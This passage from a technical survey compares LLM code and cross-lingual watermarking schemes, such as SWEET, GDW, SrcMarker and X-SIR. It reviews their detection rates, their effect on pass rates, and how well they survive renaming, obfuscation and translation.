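Gu and colleagues keep the entropy rule but replace the large model with a small network called a tagger. In their scheme, Invisible Entropy, the tagger reads the program so far and predicts only whether the next token's entropy is above a threshold. A separate search procedure chooses the threshold for each text. The scheme uses the same tagger to embed and detect the watermark.

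The tagger and its text encoder have 130 million parameters, compared with StarCoder's 15.5 billion. On HumanEval, the scheme detected 78.7% of watermarked programs with a false positive rate of at most 5%, and its pass rate was 29.4%. SWEET detected 78.9% with a pass rate of 30.1% when its detector had the full model, but only 61.5% when the detector used a 1-billion-parameter version of StarCoder instead.

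On MBPP, Invisible Entropy and SWEET with the full model each caught about 54%, with pass rates of 30.1% and 32.2%. EWD caught more, 67.8%, with a pass rate of 29.3%. Gu and colleagues trained the tagger on MBPP, so the HumanEval result is better evidence that the tagger works on unfamiliar problems.

### Grammar and strength together

Yu, Liu and Li combine several of these ideas in their Grammar-Driven Watermark, or GDW, which needs no trained predictor:

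1. The software creates a green list from the key and the preceding token, as in KGW.
2. A parser works out which tokens can come next without breaking the language's grammar. Only green tokens in this set get a bonus. After `total =`, for example, a closing bracket gets none.
3. Keywords, operators and other syntax tokens get a bonus of δ. Names, numbers and text get 2δ.
4. The detector recomputes the green lists and gives names, numbers and text twice the weight of syntax tokens in the z-score.

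The parser doesn't block invalid tokens, so the model can still generate one if its score is high enough. A wrong name can also be grammatical, so GDW would give `mean` the double bonus in the earlier example. GDW also slows generation by about 14%, mostly because of the parser.

Yu, Liu and Li compared schemes by varying each watermark's strength, plotting the detector's F1 score against the pass rate, and averaging the F1 score over the range of pass rates that all the schemes covered. GDW came first in every test, often narrowly. On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and ordinary sampling, GDW averaged 0.811, CodeIP 0.805, SWEET 0.784 and KGW 0.745. CodeIP's good result suggests that its near-zero pass rates elsewhere came from too strong a watermark, although Yu, Liu and Li had to rebuild part of CodeIP because its training code wasn't public.

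With beam search, which develops several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, plain KGW beat SWEET in all six Python tests. On the same benchmark and model, for example, KGW scored 0.832, SWEET 0.742 and GDW 0.847. One likely reason is that beam search can look ahead for a good program that happens to contain more green tokens, and SWEET gives it fewer places to do so. SWEET's advantage over KGW therefore depends on how the model picks its tokens.

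These averages are hard to turn into practical advice. In the HumanEval comparison with ordinary sampling, pass rates range from 39.0% down to 7.9%, so they include settings that nobody would use. The detection scores are also puzzling. Yu, Liu and Li say they measured F1 at 1% false positives, where a useless detector would score about 0.02. Yet none of their reported averages is below 0.666, almost exactly what a detector would score by flagging every program when half are watermarked. This suggests that some thresholds were looser than stated. STONE's averages, mostly between 0.67 and 0.69, may therefore mean that its detector found very little.

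The schemes differ in what they need to check a program and to support another programming language:

| Scheme | Detector needs, besides the key and tokenizer | A new programming language needs |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | Nothing | Nothing |
| SWEET, EWD | The original model or a close relative, and ideally the prompt | Nothing, though SWEET's threshold may need adjusting |
| CodeIP | Nothing | A newly trained type predictor |
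| STONE | A list of syntax tokens | A new list |
| Invisible Entropy | The small tagger and its text encoder | Possibly more training for the tagger |
| GDW | A list of syntax tokens | A formal grammar and a new list |

Researchers are still looking for other ways to place the mark. *Adaptive Code Watermarking Through Reinforcement Learning* trains a small companion model to place it, using feedback on correctness and detectability, and its detector works without the prompt or the full original model. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) marks only tokens that follow cues from a precomputed list, and *SynMark* (2026) hides a longer message using a bias that adapts to the syntax.

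### What theory allows

If a prompt allows only one possible program, no scheme can watermark it, because any change would reveal interference and the unchanged program would be identical to unmarked output. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) ask how little choice is enough for a watermark that is both undetectable and robust. A watermark is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can tell marked from unmarked output without the key, however many samples it sees. KGW doesn't meet this standard, because its bias changes how often words appear.

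Earlier schemes that met both conditions needed more entropy per token as the vocabulary grew, unless they made further assumptions about the model's output. Mazor and colleagues remove that dependence. They mainly require that, in a long enough stretch of output, a fixed share of the tokens each carry at least one bit of entropy, which means the model gave each of those tokens a probability of 50% or less. The other tokens can all be forced, with only one possible choice at each position.

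Their construction starts from a pseudorandom code, a string of bits that looks random but that the key holder can recognise even after many bits have changed. The software embeds one bit per token:

1. A secret hash function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary.
2. The software draws two candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities.
3. If one candidate has a 0 and the other a 1, the software writes the one that matches the next bit of the code.
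4. If both have the same value, it picks either at random.

This resembles a single match in SynthID-Text's tournament, with the code bit determining the winner. Because the code bits look random, the choice doesn't visibly change the model's probabilities.

When the model is choosing evenly between two tokens, the two draws differ half the time, and two different tokens have different hash values half the time, so the software can choose between hash values in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, the token matches the code bit by chance half the time, which gives a total match rate of 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. If a share *s* of the tokens are even choices like this and the rest are forced, the text matches the code in a fraction 1/2 + *s*/8 of positions. With *s* = 10%, that is 51.25%.

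Mazor and colleagues prove that the key holder can still recognise the code at such a low rate, even after almost half the tokens are randomly replaced. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is very hard to solve. It covers replacements at random positions, where the substitute depends only on the token it replaces. Resistance to many random deletions requires either an additional assumption about the model's output, which Mazor and colleagues consider unrealistic, or a kind of code that nobody has yet constructed. Another result covers arbitrary insertions and deletions that affect only a small share of the tokens, but it relies on a less established assumption.

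The proof applies only to long outputs, so it doesn't show that short functions are detectable. At a match rate of 51.25%, even a detector that knew every code bit and counted matches would need about 25,600 tokens to reach z = 4, compared with 256 if every token were an even choice.

### Do the results carry over from Python?

The C++ and Java comparisons use translations of the 164 HumanEval problems, so the tasks are the same in each language. SWEET keeps its advantage in C++, where Lee and colleagues found that it detected 81.7% of marked programs and KGW detected 60.4%, with pass rates of 26.2% for SWEET and 25.9% for KGW. In Java, KGW detected more programs than SWEET (51.8% compared with 45.7%), but it lowered the pass rate from 31.5% to 25.5%, while SWEET lowered it to 27.6%.

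STONE beat KGW, EWD and SWEET in both languages that Kim, Park and Han tested, and GDW stayed ahead in Java and Go in Yu, Liu and Li's tests. But the size of a scheme's advantage in one language can't be used to predict its size in another. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and beam search, GDW's lead over the next-best scheme was 0.076 in Python, 0.031 in Java and 0.018 in Go. Each language also had its own range of pass rates, so we can't tell from these scores which language is easiest to watermark.

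Program length may matter as much as the language. Lee and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.939 for KGW and 0.980 for SWEET on ClassEval, where the model writes whole Python classes instead of single functions. On HumanEval, KGW reached only 0.822 with a comparable loss of working programs.

These studies cover Python, C++, Java, Go, JavaScript and PHP, which all have plenty of training data. None tests a functional language such as Haskell or a query language such as SQL. In a rare programming language, a model might be less certain of each token, which would strengthen the watermark, as seems to happen in Kirundi, but the model would probably also write more programs that don't work.

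## Do code watermarks survive rewriting of the program?

Token watermarks in code rarely survive a thorough rewrite, even one that preserves the program's behaviour. Watermarks stored in variable names or in the choice between equivalent constructs survive more often, but only if the rewrite doesn't change those names or constructs.

Much of a program's text can change without affecting what the program does. Comments have no effect when the program runs. A variable can have almost any name, as long as every occurrence changes together. Line breaks and spacing can be changed freely in most languages, though not in Python. Many constructs can be replaced with an exact equivalent, such as a `for` loop with a `while` loop, and a program can even be translated into another programming language and still give the same results.

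Programmers make such changes for ordinary reasons. Formatters tidy the layout, and many websites shorten their JavaScript so that pages load faster. A watermark can therefore disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Code is also easier to rewrite safely than prose, because software can apply the changes by rule and run tests to check that the program still works.

### One function in two forms

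This Python function adds up a list of prices:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result += price
    return result
```

So does this one:

```python
def total(items):
    s = 0
    for x in items:
        s = s + x
    return s
```

The original has 19 tokens, counting each word, number and symbol as one and ignoring line breaks and indentation. Eleven reappear in the same order in the rewrite, but only 5 of the original's 18 pairs of neighbouring tokens and 2 of its 17 triples survive. The two versions share no run of four or more consecutive tokens.

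SynthID-Text, with its four-token window, needs intact sequences of five tokens, and none survive. KGW with a one-token window needs only intact pairs. The pairs `def total`, `total (`, `) :`, `= 0` and `0 for` survive, but they are poor evidence because the prompt often supplies the function's name and the grammar requires the colon, so the watermark had little influence on those tokens. It could influence the variable names more, but all of those have changed.

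### Early measurements

Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024) were the first to study the problem, in *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* They watermarked Python solutions to HumanEval problems with KGW and Unigram. The functions averaged only about 100 tokens, and the detectors identified fewer than 30% of them, so the team checked three functions at a time, with a threshold of z = 3. They then applied one type of rewrite five times to each program. The table gives the percentage of watermarked samples detected.

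| Rewrite | KGW: Llama-7B; CodeLlama-7B | Unigram: Llama-7B; CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79; 82 | 76; 72 |
| Renaming variables | 57; 70 | 20; 25 |
| Adding print statements | 58; 61 | 32; 26 |
| Adding code that does nothing | 38; 45 | 1; 3 |
| Adding error handling | 22; 28 | 11; 9 |
| A mixture | 34; 35 | 14; 12 |

Suresh and colleagues class all of these changes as preserving behaviour, although extra print statements do produce extra output. KGW's figures also look a little better than they should, because its false-positive rate with Llama-7B rose from zero to 6% after the added print statements and the added idle code, while Unigram's fell from 1% to zero.

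Unigram's collapse is surprising, since Zhao and colleagues proved that it tolerates twice as many edits as KGW. One likely reason is its fixed green list, which also causes problems with Tamil. Inserted statements of the same type share many tokens, and if the key makes most of those tokens red, each statement lowers the score. Another key might give a quite different result.

### Rewriting as a random walk

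Suresh and colleagues tested a few specific changes. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers rewriting that continues indefinitely. Its argument covers watermarks that need intact token sequences, such as KGW, SWEET and SynthID-Text.

One analysis treats the working programs for a task as a network, in which two programs are linked if a single permitted change turns one into the other. Permitted changes include renaming a variable and adding or deleting a comment. At each step, the rewriting software picks a permitted change at random. The rules must allow every change to be undone and must include the option of doing nothing, and the number of reachable programs must be finite.

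Under these conditions, a standard theorem about random walks implies that, after enough steps, the probability of ending at a given program no longer depends on where the walk started. Shuffling a pack of cards for long enough erases its original order in the same way.

However, the walk can't reach every working program. Renaming variables, for example, will never turn one sorting method into another. The rules therefore divide working programs into separate families, and a walk never leaves the family it started in. If all the programs in a family tended to score highly, the detector would still find the watermark after any amount of rewriting.

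Zhang and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. Their assumption, which they call distribution consistency, is that the detector flags the same share of programs in every family as it does in ordinary unmarked code. That share is the false-positive rate, ε. If a share *p*ⱼ of the marked programs start in family *j*, the detection rate after a long walk is

Σ *p*ⱼ · ε = ε

because the shares add up to 1. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would miss 99% of the rewritten programs. A shorter walk may leave some signal. If the probability of any outcome is within η of its final value, the detection rate is at most ε + η.

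Most of the argument depends on the assumption, and whether the assumption holds depends on both the rules and the watermark. It fails if the rules barely change the text. It also fails if the watermark is in something the rules never change, because then the whole family carries the mark. For example, the data-analysis library pandas has two names for the same function, `isna` and `isnull`, and a rewriting tool based only on Python's grammar won't swap one for the other. Zhang and colleagues outline a watermark based on such choices but haven't tested it.

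They tested the assumption on 1,620 marked Python programs with z-scores above 4. They ran 30 random walks of 100 steps from each program and checked whether the 30 final scores fitted the bell curve expected of unmarked code. The statistical test rejected this fit for 63 programs, or 3.9%. At the 5% significance level they used, about 81 rejections would be expected even if the assumption were exactly true. Thirty scores are too few to reveal a slight shift in one program's scores, but large shifts across many programs would have caused far more rejections.

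### Tests with ready-made tools

Zhang and colleagues also ran four existing obfuscators, programs designed to make code shorter or harder to read without changing what it does. Three changed no test results, and the fourth broke 0.21% of the programs. The experiments covered the watermarks KGW, SWEET and SynthID-Text, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B), and two benchmarks each in Python and JavaScript.

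Before rewriting, every scheme had settings on the Llama model with an AUC above 0.9 and more than 80% of the unmarked pass rate. Afterwards, 1,271 of the 1,280 AUCs were between 0.4 and 0.6, and none of the nine exceptions came from a setting that kept 80% of the pass rate. Against human-written Python, KGW's average AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.518. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to flag 1% of human programs would catch about 1.2% of the rewritten watermarked programs.

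Shortening the window didn't help KGW, which ended up near 0.5 with every window from one to four tokens, although the decay model for translated text predicts that shorter windows keep more evidence. The example function suggests that this is because the surviving token pairs tend to be ones for which the model had almost no alternative, so the watermark had little influence on them.

A stronger watermark of the same kind also failed to survive rewriting. Zhang and colleagues built an unrealistically good one by generating 500 solutions to each problem, discarding those that failed the tests, and keeping the solution with the most marked five-token sequences. Its AUC fell from 0.975 before rewriting to 0.509 after.

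Detection was weaker from the start on longer, more realistic tasks. The team had a coding agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fix 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Without a watermark, the agent solved 44%. The two KGW settings that were easiest to detect, with AUCs of 0.750 and 0.774, cut this to 26% and 16%. Seven settings kept more than 80% of the original solve rate, but their average AUC was 0.612, which fell to 0.491 after obfuscation. The solve rates are rough because each setting was run only once on the 50 tasks, but on this evidence KGW was close to useless for agent-written patches even before anyone rewrote them.

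All these experiments use only tests to evaluate the programs. Obfuscated code is often unpleasant to read, and a teacher would notice homework with only single-letter variable names. The results therefore apply best where nobody needs to read the code. Suresh and colleagues used rewrites closer to what a reader might accept, and KGW kept part of its signal after those rewrites.

### Comments and explanations

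Models often surround code with English, which has much more room for a watermark than the code does. *CODE ACROSTIC* measures how much of the signal is in that English. Using DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on HumanEval, it compares detection on the whole answer with detection on the code alone, at the same z-score threshold.

| Scheme | Caught in the whole answer | Caught in the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 24.4% | 17.1% |
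| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% |
| EWD | 87.2% | 20.7% |
| Code Acrostic | 85.4% | 34.8% |

The paper describes this drop as the effect of removing comments, but in its example the English is a paragraph of explanation after the function. Most people would leave that paragraph behind when they copied the code. A test that scores everything the model writes may therefore mostly measure a watermark in the prose rather than in the code.

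Code Acrostic's remedy is a secret list of cue tokens. The software counts what follows each token in a collection of existing code, calculates the entropy of those counts, and lists the tokens with varied continuations. (The published formula selects tokens with low entropy, which contradicts the paper's text and is presumably a misprint.) `return` would probably qualify because almost anything can follow it, but `range` would not, because an opening bracket nearly always comes next. The model favours green tokens only after a cue, and the detector counts only those positions, without running a language model.

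This caught 57 of the 164 programs from their code alone, compared with 34 for EWD. The paper gives no false-positive rate, so part of the difference could come from the threshold. The pass rate was 51.2%, compared with 53.0% for unmarked code, a difference of three problems. A much stronger bias of δ = 12 caught 59.2% but lowered the pass rate to 37.8%.

The list addresses the loss of comments, but renaming remains a problem, because Code Acrostic still derives its green lists from the preceding tokens.

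### Marks in variable names

Some schemes edit finished code instead of influencing the model's choice of tokens, so they also work on programs written by people. CodeMark, from Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking*, hides two bits in each variable name:

1. A parser finds every statement that uses the variable. The software joins their syntax trees into one graph centred on that variable.
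2. A neural network turns the graph into four different summaries of the variable's surroundings, one for each possible pair of bits.
3. A second network uses the summary for the required bits to write a new name that suits the context. For a variable that holds a file directory, it might replace `dir` with `directory`.
4. To read the mark, another network examines the new name and its surroundings and predicts the two bits.

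Because the encoding depends on the surrounding code, the same renaming can represent different bits in different places. This makes the pattern harder to spot than one based on a fixed table of synonyms.

Li and colleagues tested CodeMark on 10,955 Java functions. It recovered 87.5% of the bits, where guessing would give 50%. Rewriting loops and conditions made no difference. Changes that affected variables more directly, such as moving their declarations or altering the naming style, lowered the figure to 80.9%. Randomly renaming half the variables lowered it to 68.7%, and renaming all of them lowered it to 50.1%.

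The margin of accuracy above chance shrinks almost exactly in proportion to the share of variables renamed. With no renaming, the margin is 37.5 points. Renaming half the variables should halve it, giving an accuracy of 68.7%, which is what the experiment found. Each name holds its own bits, so changing one has little effect on the bits in the others. Once all the names have been changed, the surrounding code provides no usable signal.

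Li and colleagues count complete renaming as a failed attack because the random names made the code less natural. This defence is weak because a programmer who renames variables will usually choose sensible names.

### Choices between equivalent constructs

*Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents SrcMarker, which encodes a watermark in variable names and in choices between equivalent constructs, such as `for` or `while` loops and `i++` or `i = i + 1`. Ten such choices give up to 4,096 combinations, but few functions offer them all. The average Java function in the main dataset allowed about 18 combinations, just enough for four bits.

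One neural network picks the constructs and a new variable name, rules apply these changes, and a second network decodes the four bits. More than 97% of the marked programs still passed all their tests. The table shows the percentage of bits recovered after random rewriting.

| Rewrite | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| One construct changed | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Three constructs changed | 75.1 | 67.2 |
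| Half the variables renamed | 79.9 | 82.0 |
| All variables renamed | 62.7 | 64.1 |
| Half renamed and two constructs changed | 67.8 | 67.3 |

The watermark depends mostly on names. Yang and colleagues trained one version that used only names and another that used only constructs. The names-only version recovered 91.3% of the bits, and changing two constructs made almost no difference. The constructs-only version recovered 74.2%, and changing two constructs reduced recovery to chance.

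The team also trained a network to undo the watermark. It lowered the accuracy for Java to about 73%, but only 5% of the programs it rewrote still worked in the execution tests. That network was small, so a modern coding model might not fail in the same way. Adding a second watermark with a separately trained copy of SrcMarker lowered the original watermark's accuracy to 71% and left nearly all the code working.

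In a large project, the detector can find the watermark despite errors in individual functions, because it can combine the bits from all the functions. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, two functions are usually enough when 97% of the bits are correct. When 67.8% are correct, the detector needs about 11 functions to have an even chance of detecting the watermark, and when 62.7% are correct, it needs about 21. Half of the 213 projects in the Java test had eight functions or fewer.

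*Resilient Watermarking for LLM-Generated Codes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes ACW (AI Code Watermarking), which uses no neural network. ACW marks a program by applying selected rewriting rules that are idempotent, meaning that applying a rule a second time changes nothing. Sorting a list alphabetically is idempotent, for example. The detector can therefore apply a rule to a program and see whether anything changes. If nothing does, the program was already in the form that the rule produces. Unmarked code will sometimes be in that form by accident, so the evidence has to come from several rules together.

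The journal version, *Efficient and universal watermarking for LLM-generated code detection* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI Code Watermarking (ACW) withstands disruption of the code. Zhang and colleagues argue that an obfuscator can reverse any rule-based watermark if it happens to include the opposite rules, but they didn't test this on AI Code Watermarking. The ACW in their experiments is AST-guided Code Watermarking, a different scheme that Guo and Cheng (2025) present in *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models*. It uses a program's syntax tree during training to learn where to bias the model's tokens. After obfuscation, its AUC on 3,280 Python programs was 0.529.

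### Rules for another programming language

Construct-based watermarks have the same difficulty as older ones based on English grammar, because each language offers different choices. SrcMarker converts C, C++, Java and JavaScript into a common syntax tree format, so these four languages can share rewriting rules. A fifth language would need one component to convert its code into that format and another to convert it back.

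Some choices would also disappear in Python. SrcMarker can declare two Java variables together, as in `int i, j;`, or separately, but Python has no such declarations. Python also has no `i++`. It accepts `++i` but leaves the number unchanged, so a rule copied from Java could produce a loop that never ends and raises no error.

The networks may work on languages similar to the one they were trained on. A SrcMarker model trained on C recovered 96.0% of the watermark bits from C++ functions without further training. CodeMark's graphs don't depend on Java in principle, but Li and colleagues tested only Java and doubt their results would apply to Lisp or Erlang.

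### Translation into another programming language

None of these studies tests whether the watermark can still be detected after a program is translated into another programming language, and there seems to be no published test of this. The results for Python and JavaScript, or for Java and C++, all concern programs that stay in the language in which they were watermarked.

Translation might do less damage to code than to prose, because names can carry over unchanged. Here is the original price function in JavaScript:

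```javascript
function total(prices) {
  let result = 0;
  for (const price of prices) {
    result += price;
  }
  return result;
}
```

The literal JavaScript translation keeps 8 of the 18 token pairs in the Python original, including pairs with variable names, such as `result +=`. The Python rewrite keeps 5. A detector with a one-token window might therefore find some signal in a long program translated this literally. A detector with a four-token window would find none here, because the translation and the original share no sequence of five tokens. A translation that follows JavaScript conventions would preserve less, since `unit_price` in Python normally becomes `unitPrice` in JavaScript.

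The survival of SrcMarker's watermark would depend on whether the translator kept each choice of construct. A `while` loop in Java can stay a `while` loop in C++, but a translator may use a `for` loop instead, and the network that reads the bits would also have to work on the new language. CodeMark's names might survive better than its graphs, but CodeMark needs both to read the watermark.

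## Can a word and its translation carry the same mark?

A watermark can favour "house" and *Haus* together, so a translated word keeps its mark. Some schemes do this with clusters of dictionary words, and a newer one uses embeddings. Both approaches preserve part of the signal through translation, but too little for reliable detection, and some of the published detection rates probably come with many false alarms.

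### The two conditions

He and colleagues illustrate their two conditions with a pair of invented languages. One has the words □, ☆ and ♡, and the other has ■, ★ and ♥. Words of the same shape mean the same thing. A bilingual model has written □ and now picks ☆, which is on the green list at that position. A translator turns □ ☆ into ■ ★. The detector computes the green list that follows ■ and checks whether ★ is on it.

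In this example, the conditions are:

1. Equivalent words share a list, so ★ is green whenever ☆ is.
2. Equivalent contexts produce the same split, so the green list after ■ is the same as the one after □.

If only the first is true, the split after ■ may put both stars on the red list. If only the second is true, ☆ is still green after ■, but ★ may be red. Either way, ★ is green no more often than it would be by chance.

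Real languages can meet the second condition only roughly, because word order differs. "She bought the house" becomes *Sie hat das Haus gekauft* in German, where the word for "bought" comes last. The text before "house" includes "bought", but the text before *Haus* is only *Sie hat das* ("she has the"), so even a perfect encoder would give these two contexts different embeddings.

The two losses compound. For example, if half of the marked words have a translation on the same list, and the correlation between the splits before and after translation is 0.6, about 30% of the signal (0.5 × 0.6) survives, and a z-score of 6.5 falls to about 2.

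### A split learned from meaning

SIR, the scheme of Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models*, addresses the second condition. In place of KGW's hash, it uses a small neural network:

1. An encoder turns the text so far into an embedding.
2. The network turns that embedding into one value for each token in the vocabulary. Nearly all the values are close to +1 or −1, so the tokens with +1 act as a green list.
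3. The software multiplies the values by δ and adds them to the logits.
4. The detector recomputes the values and averages those of the tokens that appear in the text. Unmarked text should average about 0.

The network learns to give similar contexts similar splits. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two contexts' embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. With the encoder that Liu and colleagues used, the average similarity between two texts was 0.45. The training target subtracts this average from the similarity, multiplies the result by 20 and applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two contexts with a similarity of 0.55 should therefore get nearly the same split (tanh 2 = 0.96), and two with a similarity of 0.35 should get nearly opposite ones. A second training goal keeps the values balanced, so that no token is green in most contexts.

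This works well for paraphrases. After GPT-3.5 reworded English texts from LLaMA-7B, SIR's detector caught 74.0% of them at a 1% false positive rate. A version of KGW with one fixed list caught 59.0%, and the version with the longest window caught 22.5%. But Liu and colleagues warn that the detector's scores for unmarked text aren't guaranteed to average 0 on unfamiliar material.

SIR can split the vocabulary similarly for an English context and its German translation if a multilingual encoder replaces the English one. But it still assigns "house" and *Haus* separate values, so one can be green and the other red.

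### Clusters from a dictionary

X-SIR addresses the first condition. Before the model writes anything, the software sorts its vocabulary into semantic clusters, groups of tokens with the same meaning in several languages:

1. It treats every token as a node in a graph.
2. It goes through a bilingual dictionary and links two nodes whenever an entry pairs them.
3. Each set of nodes connected by links, directly or through other nodes, becomes a cluster. A token with no links forms a cluster of its own.
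4. SIR's network then produces one value per cluster, and every token in the cluster gets the same bias.

If the dictionary pairs "house" with *Haus* and *maison*, and *maison* with *casa*, all four words end up in one cluster. Such chains can also join words with different meanings. German *leicht* means both "light" and "easy", so it puts those two English words in the same cluster.

He and colleagues built their clusters from a dictionary covering English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, and tested them with Baichuan-7B. When English answers were translated into Chinese or Japanese, and Chinese answers into English, X-SIR's AUC was on average 0.221 higher than SIR's. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unmarked texts, its catch rate was 44.8 percentage points higher, but that false-alarm rate is too high for most uses.

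The results for French and German were weaker. The clusters improved the correlation between scores before and after translation but didn't reduce the relative error, so the mark lost as much strength as it did without them. He and colleagues attribute this to Baichuan's vocabulary, which covers Chinese and Japanese better. They also note that dictionaries list whole words, so the algorithm leaves word fragments outside the shared clusters.

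### A test in 17 languages

Mohamed and Gubri extended the dictionary to 17 languages to see how far the method would scale. They generated English texts with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and used Google Translate to translate them into each of the other languages. Besides X-SIR, they tested X-KGW, their own combination of KGW with semantic clusters. X-KGW hashes the preceding token as KGW does, but it splits clusters, rather than individual tokens, into green and red.

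This table gives the average AUC for each group of languages, followed by the share of marked texts detected at a 1% false positive rate. The averages for plain KGW come from the paper's figures for individual languages.

| Target languages | X-SIR | X-KGW | KGW |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource: French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese | 0.786; 15.8% | 0.792; 31.1% | 0.732; 22.6% |
| Medium-resource: Polish, Dutch, Russian, Hindi, Korean, Japanese | 0.721; 12.6% | 0.753; 26.0% | 0.694; 18.7% |
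| Low-resource: Bengali, Persian, Vietnamese, Hebrew, Ukrainian, Tamil | 0.689; 10.9% | 0.739; 22.4% | 0.673; 15.2% |

X-SIR did worst in Tamil, with an AUC of 0.560 and a catch rate of 4.9%. The resource groups are based on how many entries each language has in the MUSE dictionaries, not on how much training data it has. Mohamed and Gubri used these dictionaries to build the clusters. Ukrainian therefore counts as low-resource and Hindi as medium-resource.

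They blame the decline on a shortage of full-word tokens. *Haus* can share a cluster with "house" only if the tokenizer has a single token for it. Tokenizers have full-word tokens mostly for languages that are common in their training data, and they split words in other languages into pieces that aren't in any dictionary. Hebrew was the worst case, with only 0.13% of the dictionary's words in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Across languages, the AUC rose with the number of full-word tokens for all three models they tested. In a language with none, X-KGW would work exactly like KGW.

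Other results from the same study suggest that the shortage of full-word tokens, which clusters need, isn't the main cause of the decline. Plain KGW has no clusters, yet its AUC fell by 0.059 from high-resource to low-resource languages, slightly more than X-KGW's 0.053. Something else must make the low-resource languages harder, such as the way their words break into tokens or the quality of the translations.

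The ranking of languages also changes from model to model. With Llama-3.2-1B, X-SIR averaged 0.710 in the high-resource group, 0.645 in the medium and 0.681 in the low, and its best language was Bengali. Plain KGW's best language on the same model was Tamil, with an AUC of 0.877, although nothing in its design could carry a mark from English into Tamil. This score may come more from the few fragments that recur throughout Tamil text than from the watermark.

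Mohamed and Gubri also compared X-SIR with and without the target language in its dictionary, using the five languages that He and colleagues had covered. If the clusters carried much of the mark, adding the language should have improved detection. On Aya-23-8B, it raised the AUC by only 0.009 on average, and on Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered the AUC by 0.025. For Japanese, it made detection slightly worse in all eight comparisons. The large gain that He and colleagues measured on Baichuan therefore doesn't seem to extend to these models.

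X-KGW looks more useful, since it beat plain KGW in all 17 languages on Aya-23-8B. But X-KGW used a one-token window while KGW used its default settings, so the clusters may explain only part of the improvement.

### What clusters cost before translation

X-SIR is also harder to detect than KGW when nobody translates the text. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, tested six schemes on text that three models wrote in eleven languages. With base models, which continue a given text, X-SIR's average AUC was about 0.98. But with a single threshold for all languages, set to give 1% false positives, its detector caught 78.4% of the marked texts from Mistral-NeMo-12B, 76.6% from Gemma-3-4B and 21.5% from Qwen2.5-7B. KGW's detector caught at least 96.5% from each model.

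With Qwen, the detector caught 82% of marked Hindi texts but only 17% of marked English ones. The AUC was high, so the mark was present, but the shared threshold was too high for most languages. Using a separate threshold for each language raised the average detection rate to 79.4%.

Setting a separate threshold for each language didn't solve the problem for models trained to follow instructions, which are what most people use. With these thresholds, X-SIR's detector caught 12.5% to 30.0% of the marked texts, depending on the model, compared with 41.1% to 72.3% for KGW.

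Nemecek and colleagues didn't test SIR, so their results can't separate the effect of the clusters from that of the learned split. Schäfer and colleagues tested both SIR and X-SIR. On untranslated English, the detectors caught 99.9% of the marked texts for KGW, 97.4% for SIR and 91.9% for X-SIR, so the learned split and the clusters both seem to weaken detection.

One likely reason is that clusters remove choices a watermark could otherwise use. If "big" and "large" share a cluster, they always have the same colour, so the software can't favour one over the other. Choosing between near-synonyms is one of the easiest ways to hide a signal without changing the meaning.

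Ai and He (2026), in *PASA*, a later scheme that places its mark in clusters of embeddings, prove a general form of this trade-off. They sort all possible texts into classes and ask for a watermark that survives any rewording within a class. If the watermark must also leave the model's output distribution unchanged, the share of marked texts a detector can catch is at most

Σ min(P(k), α)

where P(k) is the probability that a text falls into class *k* and α is the permitted false-positive rate. With α = 1% and ten equally likely classes, the limit is 10%. With 50 classes it is 50%, and with 100 or more it disappears. Broader classes tolerate more rewording but leave less room for the mark. A long text can mean so many different things that the limit probably matters most for short or predictable answers.

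### A continuous score instead of clusters

A cluster is all or nothing: two words either share a bias or have unrelated ones. Al Ghanim and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025), suggested replacing the words in X-SIR's graph with numerical vectors. Schäfer and colleagues go further with Dual-Embedding Watermarking (DEW), published in June 2026, which has no clusters at all. It gives each token a score that changes gradually with the meaning of the token and its context:

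1. The secret key generates two matrices of random numbers.
2. A multilingual encoder turns the last three tokens into an embedding of 768 numbers. The first matrix converts it into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. For each of the 32 most likely next tokens, the software looks up the embedding in the model's own table. The second matrix converts it into another list of 3,072 numbers.
4. The software calculates the cosine between the context's list and each token's list, turns it into a bias and adds that to the token's logit.

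The formula for the bias is

bias = λ · tanh(0.5 · √*n* · cos)

where *n* is 3,072 and λ sets the strength. Without the right key, the cosines scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, or 0.018. With λ = 2, a token with a cosine of 0.018 gets a bias of 0.92, which multiplies its weight by 2.5. A cosine of −0.018 divides the weight by the same amount. The tanh function keeps extreme cosines from forcing unsuitable words into the text.

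The cosine itself has no meaning, since the two embeddings come from different models and the random matrices scramble them. But the matrices roughly preserve distances, so if "house" and *Haus* are close together in the model's table, they stay close after the conversion and get similar scores in the same context. The detector adds up the scores of a text's tokens. It needs the key, the tokenizer, the encoder and a table of converted token embeddings, but it doesn't run the language model.

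Averaged over many keys, the share of a token's score that survives translation is roughly the similarity between the two words multiplied by the similarity between the two contexts, at least before tanh is applied. With similarities of 0.6 and 0.7, about 42% of the score would remain, and if either similarity were zero, none would.

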